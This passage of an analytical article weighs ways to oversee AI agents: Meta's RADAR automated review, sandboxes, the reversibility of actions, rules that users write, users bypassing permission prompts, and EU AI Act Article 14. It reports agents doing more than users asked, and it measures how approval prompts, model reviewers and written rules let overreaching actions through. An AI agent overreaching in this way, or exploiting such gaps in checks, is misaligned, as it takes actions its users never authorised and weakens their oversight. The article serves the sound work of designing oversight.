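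The rates may also make the result look better than it is, because they are shares of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't put into use. If the incidents came only from the changes it did put into use, their incident rate is closer to one thirtieth of the rate for other changes than to one fiftieth.

A more useful comparison would randomly send some of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers as well. The difference in incidents would show what human review adds for this kind of change. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes at random. They report that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This finding is more relevant than the one-fiftieth figure, but it depends on Meta's own judgement in hindsight.

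The paper also says that safety stayed stable when Meta relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Readers can't check this, because the paper gives only one overall rate for incidents and one for reverts, not rates from before and after Meta relaxed the limit. The time savings are also unclear, because the paper claims that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", and no time can fall by more than 100%. It presumably means that changes with human review took several times as long.

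Even so, RADAR is a reasonable shortcut because Meta releases code in stages and can reverse a bad change, instructions that cause an incident lose their eligibility, and staff can pause the automation. The daily caps are less convincing. The highest allows 2,000 changes a day from one set of instructions, while the whole agent was deploying only about 3,000 a week at the time of the study.

### A sandbox in place of prompts

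A sandbox can remove the need for approval prompts without anyone having to predict what a command will do. If an agent works on a copy of a project, with no passwords and no network connection, a Python program can do no worse than ruin the copy and waste computing time, as long as the sandbox holds. A rule that allows every Python command is therefore acceptable there. The same rule is dangerous in Codex, because a saved rule lets matching commands run outside the sandbox.

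Teams can also move more work into the sandbox. Suppose 300 of the invented agent's 500 outside calls download software packages. If the team kept a store of approved packages in the sandbox, only 200 calls would need review. At thirty seconds each, monthly review time would fall from over four hours to one hour and 40 minutes. An "always allow" rule for downloads would save as much time, but would also give the agent a way to contact the outside world.

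An agent in a sandbox can still do things the user didn't want. Interviewees in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they had asked while staying inside the permitted workspace. Work also has to leave the sandbox eventually, and harmful code becomes dangerous when someone runs it elsewhere. A person therefore has to review the work carefully before it leaves, but they can review one finished change instead of a hundred commands.

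Other tasks consist mainly of actions that affect the outside world. An agent that answers customers has to send messages, so a sandbox can at most hold them as drafts until someone approves them.

### Actions that are hard to undo

All of this assumes that people can tell in advance which actions are reversible, but that often depends on the circumstances. A deleted file is easy to restore if a backup exists. A wrong price in a database is easy to correct until an overnight program emails it to 10,000 customers. Each command is the same whether or not there is a backup or a scheduled email, so a fixed list of "reversible" commands will sometimes be wrong.

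Yan measured a related problem by having a model sort agents' tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. The model matched the full set of human labels for 69% of 100 new tools, many of them deliberately difficult. Yan then simulated rules that each banned one kind of action. Because of the model's mistakes, the rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The model had made the remaining errors with confidence.

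The model read only each tool's name, description and input format, so it could not distinguish harmless uses of a tool from dangerous ones. A harness can do better by saving a copy before the action and confirming that the copy can be restored. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval prompts show whether and how the user can reverse an action. If the harness can't establish that an action is reversible, it should treat it as irreversible, even though this adds some prompts.

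A delay can also make an action easier to stop. Yan suggests a short countdown before a reversible action runs, with a chance to cancel it or undo it afterwards. Holding an email for five minutes would let the sender, or a late check, catch a mistake, but only if someone or something looks at the email in that time.

### Rules that users write themselves

Users might set better limits than a software company, because they know what they care about. Yan tested this by adding a third group of 35 people to the study of a simulated day of 18 actions, bringing the total to 113 participants. This group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

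| Who decided | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The user, on every action | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed some actions to the user | 53.9% |
| Rules that the user wrote in advance | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, written rules did about 20 percentage points worse than requiring approval for every action. The 14.5-point gap between written rules and model review was less certain, and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added 19 of the 35 rule writers later, without random assignment, but excluding them gave similar results.

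Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions to the user when the agent asked. Users approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Rules that decided in advance blocked 31 of 46 overreaching actions (67%), while users who were asked blocked 66 of 199 (33%). People who choose "never" are probably stricter to begin with, so this comparison makes the rules look more effective than they are.

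It is unclear why this group approved so much, but people who had just written rules may have assumed that any action still reaching them was acceptable. The result is much stronger evidence against "ask" as a safeguard than against narrow rules that allow or forbid an action without asking. The four categories were also very broad. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass they hadn't, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have been right for both.

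Users' opinions are a poor guide to whether such rules work. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, although those who wrote rules had let through the most overreach. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person on average, but when Yan included the time spent writing the rules, the total time saved was too small to be reliable.

More specific rules may work better. Yan suggests that the software could detect repeated approvals of messages to one recipient and offer a rule for that recipient alone. Since repeated approval may only reflect fatigue, the software should ask the user to confirm the rule when they aren't busy with other work.

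### Checks that people switch off

A strict check can also protect less than a looser one if it annoys people into disabling it. In mid-2026, about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts bypassed. If those sessions had no other protection and the prompts caught 80% of harmful actions in the rest, the prompts would stop 60% of harmful actions overall (0.75 × 0.8). A model reviewer that everyone left on would stop more if it caught over 60%.

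This is a good argument for replacing constant prompts with a model reviewer, but people can misuse it to defend loosening almost any check. It holds only if people who switched off the strict check start using the looser one. Some of them may not have needed prompts, and others may switch off the new check too. A team should therefore measure how often people disable each check before loosening one for everybody.

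An employer can also stop staff from turning off approval prompts. Similarly, bank customers can't turn off authentication for all their payments, even if it annoys them. But locking a badly designed check may push people to run agents on their own computers, where the company can't monitor them. It is usually better to remove the prompts that prevent the least harm for the time they take, and then lock the rest.

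### What EU law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, in assessing creditworthiness and as safety components of certain products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent usually would not.

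The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, but oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, so a prompt that people approve by reflex is weak compliance. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions for policing and border control, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

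The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The wording of Article 14 does not rule out model reviewers, narrow rules or sampling. However, nobody can override an irreversible action after it has run, so a company whose high-risk agent takes such actions would have trouble complying if it checked them only afterwards or checked only a sample.
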